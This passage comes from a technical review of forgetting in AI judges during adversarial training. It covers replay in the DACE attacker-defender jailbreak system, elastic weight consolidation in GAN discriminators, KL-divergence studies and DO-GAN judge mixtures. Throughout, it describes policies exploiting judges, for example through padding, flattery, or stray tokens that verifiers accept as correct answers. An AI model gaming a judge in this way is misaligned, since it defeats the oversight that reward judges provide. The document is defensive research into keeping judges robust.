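| Second replay fails | 0.9 | 2 | 1.9/4.9 ≈ 0.39 |

DACE deletes an entry once its mean is below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2. Under this rule, the attack in the table stays in the buffer after the first failed replay and is deleted after the second, although one passage in the paper puts the earliest deletion later.

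DACE chooses attacks for replay by Thompson sampling. It draws one random number from each entry's Beta distribution and replays the 32 attacks with the highest numbers. A new entry draws a number above 0.9 about 19% of the time. After decay and one failed replay, that falls to about 3%. DACE therefore concentrates on attacks that are new or still working, and only occasionally returns to one that has failed. An earlier system, SSP, instead sets priorities from a judge's score and the number of visits. Yu and colleagues object that a single lucky refusal in SSP can push a dangerous attack down the list.

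DACE deletes an attack after two replays in a row in which all four replies are safe, so it can delete attacks that still work. If an attack gets an unsafe reply 10% of the time, the chance that all four replies are safe is 0.9⁴, or 66%, and the chance of this happening twice in a row is 43%. Yu and colleagues point out that deletion removes only one example, not a whole kind of attack. They sort attacks into 120 categories by kind of harm and style, and reward the attacker for filling sparse ones, so it may produce similar attacks again. This protection depends on the attacker, because the buffer no longer holds the deleted example.

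Few entries are replayed often. Ten rounds of 15 defender steps, with 32 replays per step, make 4,800 replays, or just over one per entry in a full buffer.

A judge that returns a score could use a simpler method. Its score for a stored answer changes only when its weights do, so scoring each pair once shows whether it still ranks the exploit below the honest answer. Checking 4,000 stored pairs takes 8,000 scores, about a sixth as many as a round of policy training took in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. Developers could therefore test the whole buffer every round and see which exploits the judge has started to miss. Estimating a probability makes more sense for judges that write out their reasoning, because their verdicts can vary from one attempt to the next.

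### Evidence that the defender kept its defences

Yu and colleagues saved attackers and defenders from different rounds and tested them against each other on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Each attacker became less successful against every later defender. Attackers from an earlier round than the defender succeeded at most 1.88% of the time, while those from the same round succeeded between 1.56% and 3.44% of the time. The old attackers wrote new attacks, so the test measures more than whether defenders remember stored prompts. However, 1.88% of the 320 requests is six successes, and the test included no defender trained without replay.

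The paper's appendices do include an ablation without replay. For each version of the system, the researchers took 4,000 attacks stored around a given training step and tried them on that version's final defender. The table gives the share that succeeded.

| Version | Attacks from around step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 7.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| Without replay | 24.5% | 20.1% | 12.8% |
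| Without the reward for varied attacks | 9.4% | 11.2% | 11.7% |

Without replay, the oldest attacks worked best against the final defender, succeeding 3.4 times as often as in the full system. Forgetting would produce this pattern. A general drop in training quality is a less likely explanation, because removing the reward for variety did not produce the same pattern. Of the experiments discussed so far, this is the most direct comparison of a model with and without replay on old exploits.

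The evidence is still thin because Yu and colleagues ran each version only once, and each final defender faced attacks from its own run, which may have differed in difficulty. Replay also drew on the stored attacks, so the full system's defender had probably trained on some of its test prompts and might have learned those without keeping a defence against similar ones. Yu and colleagues describe the training budgets as matched but also mention that replay requires extra replies, so it is unclear whether the version without replay trained on more new attacks to compensate.

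Removing replay also raised the share of successful attacks on WildJailbreak, a public set of adversarial requests, from 6.8% to 16.0%. On another test, the defender complied with 90.0% of harmless requests instead of 94.0%, perhaps because the buffer includes harmless requests that the defender once refused. Replay helped much less on its own. Adding it to MAGIC, an earlier method that trains an attacker and defender in turn, lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak only from 19.8% to 17.8%. Yu and colleagues conclude that replay is worth the extra computation only when the stored attacks are varied.

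All these WildJailbreak figures come from Qwen3Guard, the model that supplied the training reward. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, full DACE beats MAGIC by 13 points. With GPT-4o, the gap between the same two defenders was only half a point (25.7% for DACE and 26.2% for MAGIC), and with WildGuard it was 21 points. The 9.2 points apparently lost by removing replay could also shrink or grow with a different judge.

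Yu and colleagues also tried five automated attackers that neither method had trained against, with GPT-4o as the judge. Every attacker succeeded least often against DACE on all three base models. Averaged over the five attackers and the unaltered requests, success rates against DACE were 4.3 to 11.3 percentage points lower than against MAGIC. The strongest attacker still succeeded 42.8% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender. The researchers report no such test for the version without replay, so these results don't show whether the buffer caused the gain.

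### A forgetting measure that can miss forgetting

Yu and colleagues define forgetting differently from the measure introduced earlier, which starts from a judge's best past accuracy. Let H be the attacks that the round-a attacker used successfully against the round-a defender, and let A_t(x) be the chance that attack x succeeds against the round-t defender. Their measure is

F(a, t) = the average over x in H of [A_t(x) − A_a(x)]

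A positive value means that the defender is more vulnerable to these attacks than when they first worked. Suppose a set of attacks succeeds 80% of the time in round 1, 5% in round 3 and 60% in round 6. Then F(1, 6) = 60 − 80 = −20 points, which indicates improvement since round 1, even though the share of these attacks that the defender stops fell from 95% in round 3 to 40% in round 6. By the usual measure, that drop is 55 points of forgetting.

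The paper's training objective penalises the largest value of F over all starting rounds. That does not fix the problem, because the formula still compares each set of attacks with the round in which it first worked. These attacks are in H because they succeeded, so their starting success rate tends to be high and leaves little room for a later increase. If researchers estimated the starting rate only from the attempts that put the attacks in H, it would be 100%, and F could never be positive.

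A better baseline is the lowest success rate since the attacks first appeared:

forgetting(a, t) = A_t(H) − the smallest of A_a(H), A_{a+1}(H), …, A_t(H)

Here A_t(H) is the average success rate over the whole set. The average is taken before the minimum because some attacks will fail in a given round by luck, and taking the minimum for each attack separately would count that luck as a lost defence. To calculate this, developers have to save the defender from every round, or at least run the stored attacks on it before starting the next round.

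The appendix test avoids the high starting rate by reporting only how often stored attacks succeed at the end. The 24.5% without replay could therefore include both attacks that the defender once stopped and attacks that it never learned to stop. For full DACE, the grid of saved attackers and defenders also covers the stages in between, and it shows attack success rates falling with each later defender. A similar grid for the version without replay would show how much that defender had forgotten.

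### How much of each batch should be old

DACE's defender trains on 64 new attacks and 32 old ones at each step, so a third of the batch is replay. Yu and colleagues do not compare this with other ratios. Because the replay share is fixed, as in Kirchner and colleagues' mixture, each old exploit is replayed less often as more accumulate. If the 32 replayed attacks rotated evenly through all 120 attack categories, each category would appear about once every four batches.

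*Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a learning algorithm to choose which failures to train on. The classifier being trained decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Like a judge, it assigns a verdict to a piece of text, but most of these verdicts are far less contested than judgements about values. A language model writes new test sentences, and the system keeps those the classifier gets wrong and groups them into failure modes, such as mistakes about negation or numbers.

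A contextual bandit then selects among the failure modes. This type of algorithm makes repeated choices using a description of each option, and learns from the reward that follows each choice. Here the description includes the number of examples, the classifier's loss and the novelty of the failure mode. The classifier retrains on a mixture of its original data and the selected failures. The bandit's reward rises with accuracy on difficult validation examples and falls with forgetting of the original data and with the amount of data used.

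The bandit chooses the failure modes, but a formula divides the example budget among them in proportion to their size. If the budget is 100 examples and the two selected modes have 900 and 100 failures, the larger gets 90 examples and the smaller gets 10. The judge would get little practice on a rare but harmful exploit even when the bandit selects it. The penalty for forgetting is also based on the original data, so on its own it would not penalize the loss of a failure mode learned two rounds earlier. A team training a judge could add accuracy on each old exploit family to the reward.

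The method raised a small RoBERTa classifier's accuracy from 88.48% to 92.60% on one standard test and from 54.67% to 71.99% on another. These gains come from the whole process of generating, checking and selecting examples, so they do not show which ratio of old to new data works best. The method may also work poorly for large judges, because the bandit gets only one reward each time the classifier retrains, and a project with four or five rounds would give it very little to learn from. Developers could instead adjust the ratio by hand, adding old examples when accuracy on held-out old exploits falls and removing some when the judge is slow to learn new exploits.

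### Extra training and wrong labels

DACE's stored attacks take up little memory, but replay adds computation because the defender must reply to 96 prompts instead of 64. Yu and colleagues estimate that this means 50% more replies in the defender's stage and 25% more in the whole round. Replay adds less computation for a judge that only returns scores, because it generates no text. In Bukharin and colleagues' setup, 50% more judge training would add 16 GPU-hours to the 224 GPU-hours of ordinary RLHF.

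Wrong or outdated labels can be a bigger problem than the extra computation. DACE partly avoids this problem by storing only the attack, so the guard model scores new replies each time the attack is replayed. But if the guard model consistently flags acceptable replies to a stored prompt, that prompt counts as a successful attack every time and stays in the buffer. Yu and colleagues warn that training can amplify such biases. They excluded sexual content from their categories because the guard model too often flagged harmless prompts about it.

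A replay buffer for a preference judge usually stores the verdict on each pair of responses, and prioritised replay can favour verdicts that are outdated. Suppose developers change their guidelines, and a fifth of the stored pairs now have the wrong label. The judge learns the new standard and scores the better response in every pair two points above the other. Its Bradley–Terry loss is then 0.13 on each correctly labelled pair and 2.13 on each mislabelled one. Uniform replay would draw mislabelled pairs a fifth of the time. Replay weighted by loss would draw them about four-fifths of the time and push the judge back towards the old standard.

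Checking examples before they enter the buffer can remove some wrong labels. Kazoom and colleagues keep a generated example only if three language models all agree with its intended label. This check misses errors that all three models share. For a judge of values, requiring all three to agree would also remove contested cases and leave mostly easy ones in the buffer.

Checking labels when examples enter the buffer cannot catch those that go stale later. Developers can record which version of the guidelines each label followed, and relabel or delete the affected examples when the guidelines change. Relabelling with a model is cheap, but relabelling by people costs about as much as labelling new examples, which removes much of the saving from replay. A short window like the one Fanconi and colleagues use removes stale labels without extra work, but it discards correct labels on old exploits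 at the same rate.

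## Elastic weight consolidation in image discriminators

Replay requires developers to keep the old examples, but privacy rules may forbid this, or there may be too many to store, as Thanh-Tung and Tran argue about images. Once a round is over, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs only a copy of the old judge's weights and an estimate of how much each weight mattered. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), for networks that learn several tasks in turn.

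Most of the judges discussed so far restart from a base model each round, so they have no weights from earlier rounds for EWC to preserve. Most of the evidence on EWC in judges therefore comes from GAN discriminators, which keep updating the same weights throughout training.

### From old data to a penalty

Let θ be the judge's weights, A the old data and B the new data. One can treat training as a search for the most probable weights given everything the judge has seen. If A and B are independent samples, Bayes' rule gives

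log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss on the new data with its sign reversed. The second is the log of the posterior, which is how probable each setting of the weights is given the old data A. The posterior contains everything that A can contribute, so a developer who had the exact posterior could delete A without losing anything.

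Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian centred on θ*, the weights at the end of training on A. The log of a Gaussian falls with the squared distance from its centre, and it falls faster when the Gaussian's precision (the inverse of its variance) is higher. A weight has high precision if a small change to it would make the old labels much less probable.

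A full precision matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries for a judge with 8 billion weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues keep only the diagonal, one number per weight, and take it from the Fisher information:

F_i = E[(∂ log p(label | example, θ) / ∂θ_i)²], measured at θ = θ*

Near a minimum of the loss, the Fisher information equals the loss's second derivative, or curvature, but calculating it takes only first derivatives. The judge then trains on the new data with this loss:

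L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_B is the loss on the new data, and λ sets how much the old data count relative to the new. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that mattered more for the old data.

For a Bradley–Terry judge, let d be the difference between the scores of the two answers and p = σ(d) the probability that the first one wins. Then F_i is the average of p(1 − p)(∂d/∂θ_i)² over the old pairs, so a weight counts as important if changing it shifts the score difference on pairs where the judge is still somewhat unsure.

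### A judge with two weights

Suppose a judge has only two weights, which set how many points it subtracts for length and for praising the user. After a round of training against padding, the length weight is 2 and the praise weight is 1. The judge's fit to the padding data depends heavily on the length weight (F = 9) and hardly at all on the praise weight (F = 0.25).

The next round is about flattery, and the honest answers in it happen to be longer than the flattering ones. Left alone, the new data would move the length weight to 0 and the praise weight to 3. Let the new loss be ½(length − 0)² + ½(praise − 3)², and let λ be 1. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives each weight's new value:

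- Length: (0 + 9 × 2) / (1 + 9) = 1.8
- Praise: (3 + 0.25 × 1) / (1 + 0.25) = 2.6

The new data pull both weights by 2, but the length weight moves by only 0.2 while the praise weight moves by 1.6. The table compares this result with training under no penalty and under a uniform penalty of the same average strength. Its estimates of the damage to the old skill use the same quadratic approximation as EWC.

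| Training on the new data | Length weight | Praise weight | Increase in old loss | Remaining new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 3 | 18.5 | 0 |
| Uniform penalty | 1.64 | 1.36 | 0.58 | 2.70 |
| EWC | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.50 | 1.70 |

EWC does better than the uniform penalty on both kinds of data because it most strongly resists changes to the weight that matters most for the old data. But it does not fully learn the new data. Nearly all of the remaining loss, 1.62 out of 1.70, comes from the length weight, so the judge still marks down long honest answers in the flattery data.

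Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that classified handwritten digits. For each new task, they rearranged the pixels of every image using one new shuffle. Plain training made the network forget the first task. A uniform penalty on weight changes preserved much of the first task but made the second hard to learn. With EWC, the network learned the second task well and retained the first.

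They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, capping the score for each game at 1, or human level, so the maximum total was 10. Agents without EWC never reached a total of 1. Agents with EWC learned several games, though they fell short of ten separate networks trained on one game each. Besides EWC, these agents had two other forms of memory, replay buffers for recent play and a small number of weights reserved for each game.

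### Testing a discriminator on earlier fakes

Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to judges in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*. They argue that each version of the generator is a new task for the discriminator. Unlike the shuffled-digit tasks, these tasks come from an opponent, because the generator changes in whatever way makes the discriminator fail.

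To measure the forgetting directly, they trained a GAN on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and had the generator produce a new dataset of 70,000 fake digits after every 50 of its updates. They then reset the discriminator and trained it to convergence on each dataset in order, without showing it fakes from earlier ones. After each stage, they measured the share of held-out fakes from the current and earlier datasets that it recognised as fake.

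With plain training, accuracy on the previous set fell steeply as soon as the discriminator had trained on the next. With EWC, it fell less. Liang and colleagues plot the accuracies without stating the values, and they conclude that there is still much room to improve.

This experiment fits the definition of forgetting used for judges more closely than most reward-model experiments, since it tests one judge repeatedly on stored exploits, with and without the remedy. But its test sets contain only fakes, so they cannot distinguish better memory from a greater tendency to call any image fake. The paper does not report accuracy on real digits alongside these curves. The fakes also came from a finished run, so the experiment could not show cycling.

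Thanh-Tung and Tran found independent evidence of forgetting while the generator was still training. They tracked the scores of a fixed set of fake digits from step 10,000 to step 200,000. An ordinary discriminator's scores for the same fake seemed to vary randomly over time. A discriminator with a zero-centred gradient penalty, which discourages abrupt changes in score between real and fake images, consistently scored the old fakes below 0.5.

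That penalty stores nothing about earlier weights. Thanh-Tung and Tran explain that it teaches the discriminator to score real images as local peaks, which helps against every generation of fakes, so later training is less likely to erase what it learned. A judge of text might similarly forget less if it learned what makes an answer good than if it learned to spot one exploit after another. But good answers to moral questions vary much more than handwritten digits do.

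### Adapting the penalty to continuous training

Ordinary EWC assumes a few separate tasks. GAN training has no clear boundaries between tasks, and if every update counted as one, the method would have to store a new set of weights and Fisher values each time. Early discriminators are also poor, so a permanent penalty could lock in their mistakes, a problem Liang and colleagues call "continual not learning".

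They solve the first problem by counting every α training steps as a task. For the second, they use the fact that a sum of quadratic penalties is itself a quadratic penalty. For each weight, it is enough to keep two running totals:

- S_k = γS_{k−1} + Q_k
- P_k = γP_{k−1} + Q_kθ*_k

Q_k is the weight's importance in task k, and θ*_k is its value at the end of that task. The new penalty pulls the weight towards P_k / S_k, an average of its past values that favours those from tasks where the weight mattered most. The penalty's coefficient is proportional to S_k. The discount γ is below 1, so the influence of old tasks fades, which deals with the third problem.

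Suppose a weight ended the first task at 2 with an importance of 9, and the second at 0.5 with an importance of 1. With γ = 0.9, S is 0.9 × 9 + 1 = 9.1 and P is 0.9 × 9 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 16.7. The penalty then pulls the weight towards 16.7 / 9.1 = 1.84, which is close to its value after the first task because its importance was higher there.

The published algorithm saves time by estimating Q_k as the square of one batch's average gradient. The Fisher formula averages the squared gradients of individual examples, and the difference can be large. If two examples give a weight gradients of 1 and -1, their average is 0, so the algorithm assigns the weight an importance of 0, while the Fisher formula assigns it 1.

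### Effects on image quality

Liang and colleagues first tried the adapted penalty on a generator that had to imitate eight clusters of points around a circle, a task like Thanh-Tung and Tran's. They ran each method ten times for 25,000 steps. The table gives the average Inception Score, a rough measure of quality and variety on which the real data score about 7.87. The half-life, calculated from α and γ, is the number of steps after which a past task counts half as much in the penalty.

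| Discriminator | Half-life of a past task | Inception Score | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | None | 2.84 | 87.6 |
| Uniform penalty towards past weights | 140 steps | 7.31 | Not reported |
| EWC, α = 1,000, γ = 0.8 | 3,100 steps | 7.48 | 82.8 |
| EWC, α = 100, γ = 0.98 | 3,400 steps | 7.49 | 80.6 |
| EWC, α = 10, γ = 0.99 | 690 steps | 7.67 | 73.9 |

All three EWC settings helped greatly, but the uniform penalty achieved most of the same gain without estimating which weights mattered. The best EWC setting also discounted past tasks fastest. After 5,000 steps, its penalty gives a past task less than 1% of its original weight, compared with about a third for the other two. Some of a past task's influence can last longer than this, because the penalty also kept later weights near earlier ones. Even so, judging by these scores, much of the benefit seems to have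 come from slowing and steadying the discriminator, and less from preserving its knowledge of old fakes. Liang and colleagues also note that EWC can be viewed as slowing the discriminator weight by weight.

The gains on photographs were smaller. The researchers measured them with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of real ones. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, adding EWC to a standard GAN lowered the distance from 12.52 to 10.92. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images of animals and vehicles, it lowered the same type of GAN's distance from 41.44 to 34.84. Two stronger GANs improved less, from 30.23 to 29.67 and from 27.21 to 25.51.

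They also added EWC to a text discriminator, in a GAN that writes image captions. The captions' BLEU-4 score, which measures how much they overlap with human-written captions in runs of up to four words, rose from 0.567 to 0.594. But the captions also became more like one another, and the corresponding overlap among them rose from 0.317 to 0.388. This discriminator is the closest of their judges to one that scores language, but telling generated captions from real ones is a very different task from judging values.

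None of these measures shows how many old fakes the discriminator would still catch. Liang and colleagues also did not compare their penalty with replay. They object that an earlier replay method, which filled half of each batch with old fakes, needs a store of samples and halves the number of new ones in each batch.

### Where the approximation fails

The quadratic penalty is accurate only near the old weights. Suppose a single weight sets the margin by which a judge scores honest answers above padded ones. At a margin of 4, the judge gives the honest answer a 98% chance of winning. The curvature of the loss there is 0.018, so with λ = 1 the penalty for letting the margin fall to 0, where each answer has a 50% chance, is ½ × 0.018 × 4² = 0.14. The real loss on the pair would rise by 0.67, almost five times the penalty.

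A judge that had learned to detect padding less well, with a margin of 1, would have a curvature of 0.197, or 11 times as high. EWC can therefore give the weakest protection to the exploits a judge catches most confidently. Raising λ strengthens that protection, but it also makes every other weight harder to change.

Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix causes another error. Suppose 100 weights all add to the same margin, and each has a Fisher value of f. If each weight falls by 0.1, the margin falls by 10, and the loss rises by ½f × 10² = 50f under the full quadratic approximation. The diagonal penalty counts each weight's change separately, giving only ½f × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5f. Many small changes in the same direction can therefore undo an old skill while barely raising the penalty.

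Kirkpatrick and colleagues checked their importance estimates by adding noise to the weights of an agent trained on one Atari game. Noise that favoured weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the estimates were informative. But noise in directions that should have had no effect did as much harm as the noise that favoured low-Fisher weights. The researchers conclude that their method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

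The penalty also stiffens as rounds accumulate. If each of ten rounds gave the length weight in the example an importance of 9, its total stiffness would be 90. New data that would move the weight by 2 without the penalty would move it by only 2 / 91, or about 0.02. A discount of 0.8 per round keeps the stiffness below 45 but weakens the protection of the earliest rounds.

A policy can make this stiffness worse. A judge that strongly penalises length may overrate very short answers that leave out the substance. If those answers score well, the policy will learn to produce them, and correcting the judge then means lowering the weight that EWC protects most. To move that weight halfway from 2 to 0, the developers would have to count the new data nine times as heavily. Even without any information about the EWC penalty, the policy keeps producing whatever still scores well, so it exploits errors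 for longest where the judge changes most slowly.

No experiment here isolates this effect. EWC improved GANs whose generators were free to respond to it, so the effect did not outweigh the benefits there. A judge of values could be more vulnerable to the effect, because many of the outputs that exploit such a judge overdo something good in moderation, such as brevity, caution or politeness.

Mistaken labels are harder to correct under EWC than under replay. Developers can relabel the pairs in a replay buffer, but EWC's running totals combine the results of every round without recording what each example contributed. Developers can weaken the whole penalty, but they cannot remove only one outdated rule from it.

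### Storage, computation and slower learning

EWC requires two extra values for every weight, its old value and its importance. At two bytes per value, that is 32 gigabytes for a judge of 8 billion parameters. With a separate penalty for each round, ten rounds would need 320 gigabytes, but the running totals keep the requirement at 32. A replay buffer of 100,000 text comparisons, at 10 kilobytes each, takes up 1 gigabyte. Saving storage is therefore a poor reason to choose EWC over replay for a text judge. EWC makes more sense when developers have to delete the old data.

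In the experiment with eight clusters, EWC reduced training steps per second by 5% to 16%, depending on how often it updated the running totals. It needs no new labels and adds no scoring while the policy trains, which is its main advantage over an ensemble. However, a proper Fisher estimate requires a separate gradient for each example, and developers must calculate it before they delete the old data.

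How much EWC limits new learning depends on λ. In the two-weight example, the new loss was 1.70 with EWC and zero with plain training. Liang and colleagues tested their discriminator on each new set of fakes and on the earlier ones, but they give no figures for how much EWC limited its learning of the new sets.

### KL divergence and forgetting in language models

Researchers have recently questioned whether changes in weights are the right thing to control in language models, though their studies concern policies rather than judges. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. For similar performance on a new task, models trained with reinforcement learning lost much less of their earlier ability.

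The best predictor of forgetting was how far a model's answers had moved from those of the starting model on the new task's prompts:

KL = the average over new prompts x of E[log π₀(y | x) − log π(y | x)]

The starting model π₀ generates the answers y, whereas in Wolf and colleagues' measure the current policy generated them. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the prediction on a small network that had learned to sort digits into odd and even and to recognise items of clothing. They trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. A curve fitted to the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for a curve fitted to the Fisher-weighted change in weights, the quantity EWC penalises. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

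This is another sign that the EWC penalty measures the wrong thing to some degree. It does not show that EWC fails, because restraining a quantity can help even if it is a mediocre predictor in unpenalised runs. Shenfeld and colleagues themselves describe EWC as a rough way of limiting KL divergence.

Their predictor, KL divergence, may also work less well for judges. Many different answers can solve a policy's new task, so training can often find a solution close to the old model. But a judge that compares two answers has only one right verdict on each pair. If retraining lowers the judge's probability that a flattering answer wins from 90% to 5%, as the developers intend, the KL divergence on that pair is about 2.4 nats, whether or not the judge forgets anything else.

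In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they attribute this to the model training on its own current answers. Removing the KL penalty from their reinforcement-learning runs made little difference in most settings. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned a set of general-knowledge questions by supervised fine-tuning, its average accuracy on other tasks fell by 38.5 points, but it did not fall with reinforcement learning. However, the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

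A judge that returns only a score writes no answers of its own to train on. It learns from fixed labels, much as a policy does in supervised fine-tuning, so developers cannot assume that it will forget as little as a policy trained with reinforcement learning. A judge that writes its reasoning could train on its own critiques, as Self-Play Critic did.

Models trained with reinforcement learning do not always forget so little. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues trained models that read images and text on five recent sets of reasoning problems, one after another. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, with and without a KL penalty on the current task's data. The last column of the table shows the drop in average accuracy from just after the model learned each task to the end of training.

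| Model | KL penalty | Just after each task | After all five tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | No | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 points |
| 4 billion parameters | Yes | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 points |
| 2 billion parameters | No | 55.9% | 44.3% | 11.6 points |
| 2 billion parameters | Yes | 48.8% | 42.3% | 6.5 points |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention, but their results are slightly more favorable than that. The drop was about 40% smaller with the penalty in both models, so it reduced forgetting but did not prevent it. In the smaller model, the penalty also limited learning so much that final accuracy was lower than without it.

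They argue that the penalty looked at the wrong data. What limits the loss of an old skill is the KL divergence on the old task's prompts:

loss in average reward ≤ B √(HD / 2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens (words or parts of words), and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. The guarantee is weak for long answers. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token still allows a loss of 0.22.

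For small changes in the weights, the Fisher penalty approximates this old-task divergence, so in principle EWC controls a better quantity than a KL penalty on new data does. Developers who still have the old comparisons could skip the approximation and penalise the judge directly for changing its verdicts on them. This would be a form of replay that uses the old judge's scores instead of the labels, so it would also preserve the old judge's mistakes.

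Luo and colleagues consider Fisher estimates too cumbersome for large models spread over many machines. Their method protects the weights that moved furthest during earlier tasks and penalises the absolute size of any change to them. With a 4-billion-parameter model and a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, it raised final average accuracy from 55.9% to 67.3%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%. A squared penalty on the weights that moved furthest gave 57.4%, because it allowed many small changes that added up, much as in the example with 100 weights.

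EWC also uses a squared penalty, but unlike this version, it weights each change by importance. The main comparison does not include EWC, but the result still shows that protecting selected weights can work in a fairly large modern policy.

None of these studies puts a weight penalty on a preference reward model or a language-model judge. The gradient method in *HPSv3++* protected a preference judge for images, but it needed the old comparisons. Without a test on a judge's own old exploits, Liang and colleagues' discriminator curves remain the most direct evidence for EWC in a judge. In those curves, EWC slows forgetting, but the forgetting is still clearly visible.

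## Keeping past discriminators as a weighted mixture

A saved copy of an earlier discriminator forgets nothing, unlike one that keeps training under EWC, but developers must decide how much weight to give each copy. The ensembles in iterated RLHF treated all saved judges alike. *DO-GAN* (Aung, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calculates the weights instead. It saves generators as well as discriminators, tests them against each other, and finds the mixture of discriminators that performs best against the most damaging saved generator.

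Researchers had already tried GANs with several discriminators. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) trained up to about five side by side and adjusted each one's influence during training. Some collapsed and lost most of their influence. Because all of them kept training, none preserved an earlier stage of training.

### The double oracle procedure

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent, and an oracle is any routine that finds one. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced the double oracle procedure, which uses one such routine for each player, to plan a robot's route past hidden sensors. DO-GAN applies it to images in six steps:

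1. Train one generator and one discriminator in the usual way and save both.
2. Run every saved generator against every saved discriminator on a few batches of data, and record the discriminator's loss in a payoff table. The generators' side wants high entries and the discriminators' side wants low ones.
3. Solve the table. The solution gives each side a mixture, meaning a probability for each of its saved networks, such that neither side can gain by changing its own mixture.
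4. Train a new generator against discriminators drawn at random with those probabilities, and a new discriminator against generators drawn in the same way.
5. Save both new networks and fill in the missing entries of the table.
6. Return to step 3, unless neither new network improved on its side's mixture by more than a small set amount.

Let U(i, j) be the loss of discriminator j against generator i, and d_j the probability of discriminator j. Solving the table for the discriminators means finding the smallest v for which

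Σ_j d_j U(i, j) ≤ v for every saved generator i, with every d_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j d_j = 1

The value v is the worst average loss that any saved generator can cause. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

In DO-GAN, each new network starts from random weights, and the new discriminator trains on fakes from old generators that have positive probability. The method therefore combines a past-judge ensemble with an opponent pool, so its results cannot show which of the two helped.

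McMahan and colleagues proved that the procedure reaches the solution of the full game if each player has finitely many strategies. In one of their robot problems, the opponent had 328 possible sensor placements and the procedure finished after 47 rounds. But Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that the number of rounds can grow exponentially in some games played over several moves. The convergence proof does not cover GANs, which have infinitely many possible weight settings. GAN training also finds only approximate best responses, and on photographs DO-GAN trains each new network for only one epoch.

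### When an old judge gets weight

The payoff table shows how often each exploit wins. In the invented example, flattery beats an honest answer 61% of the time with the round-1 judge, which never trained on flattery.

| Exploit | Round-1 judge | Round-2 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | 5% | 30% |
| Flattery | 61% | 6% |

If the developers use only the round-2 judge, the policy does best by padding, which wins 30% of the time. Now let q be the probability that the round-1 judge decides a comparison:

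- Padding wins 5q + 30(1 − q) = 30 − 25q percent of the time.
- Flattery wins 61q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 55q percent of the time.

The worst-case win rate is lowest at q = 24/80 = 0.3, where both exploits win equally often, 22.5% of the time. The old judge gets 30% of the weight because it is better than the new judge at catching the exploit that works best on the new judge.

The round-1 judge gets no weight without that advantage. Suppose replay had kept the round-2 judge almost as good as the round-1 judge at catching padding, so that padding won only 5.5% of the time. The policy's best option would then be flattery, at 6%, and any weight on the round-1 judge would make flattery win more often.

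In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured real entries of this kind for seven language-model judges that compare mathematics answers with a reference. They gave each judge 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer on 471 problems and counted how often it accepted them as correct. The table shows results for three of the judges and two of the kinds of answer.

| Exploit | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Verifier fine-tuned from it | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
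|---|---|---|---|
| A lone "{" | 13% | 63% | 84.7% |
| "Thought process:" | 37% | 61% | 3.2% |

Between the first two judges, the older one would get all the weight if the payoff table contained only exploits, because the fine-tuned verifier accepts both exploits more often. But such a table leaves out accuracy on ordinary answers, where the fine-tuned verifier is better, at 97.9% against 93.3%. DO-GAN avoids this problem because its discriminator's loss includes mistakes on real images.

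The DeepSeek and Qwen judges have opposite weaknesses. For these two exploits, the best mixture uses the DeepSeek judge 77% of the time and accepts each exploit about 29% of the time, compared with a worst case of 37% for the DeepSeek judge alone. Passing an answer only when both judges accept it (taking the minimum) would lower the rates further, to at most 13% for the brace and 3.2% for the opener, but either judge could then reject a correct answer.

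### Three ways to store the mixture

The basic version of DO-GAN keeps every network, so storage grows with the number of rounds. Aung and colleagues consider this impractical for real images and report no image scores for it. They propose two versions that need less storage. One removes the lowest-probability networks once a side has more than ten. The other keeps a single network per side, plus its weights from the previous round, and uses an EWC penalty to retain earlier knowledge. The table applies the three schemes to a judge of 8 billion parameters at two bytes per value.

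| Version | What it stores | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | One judge per round | 160 GB | 800 GB |
| Prune | At most ten judges | 160 GB | 160 GB |
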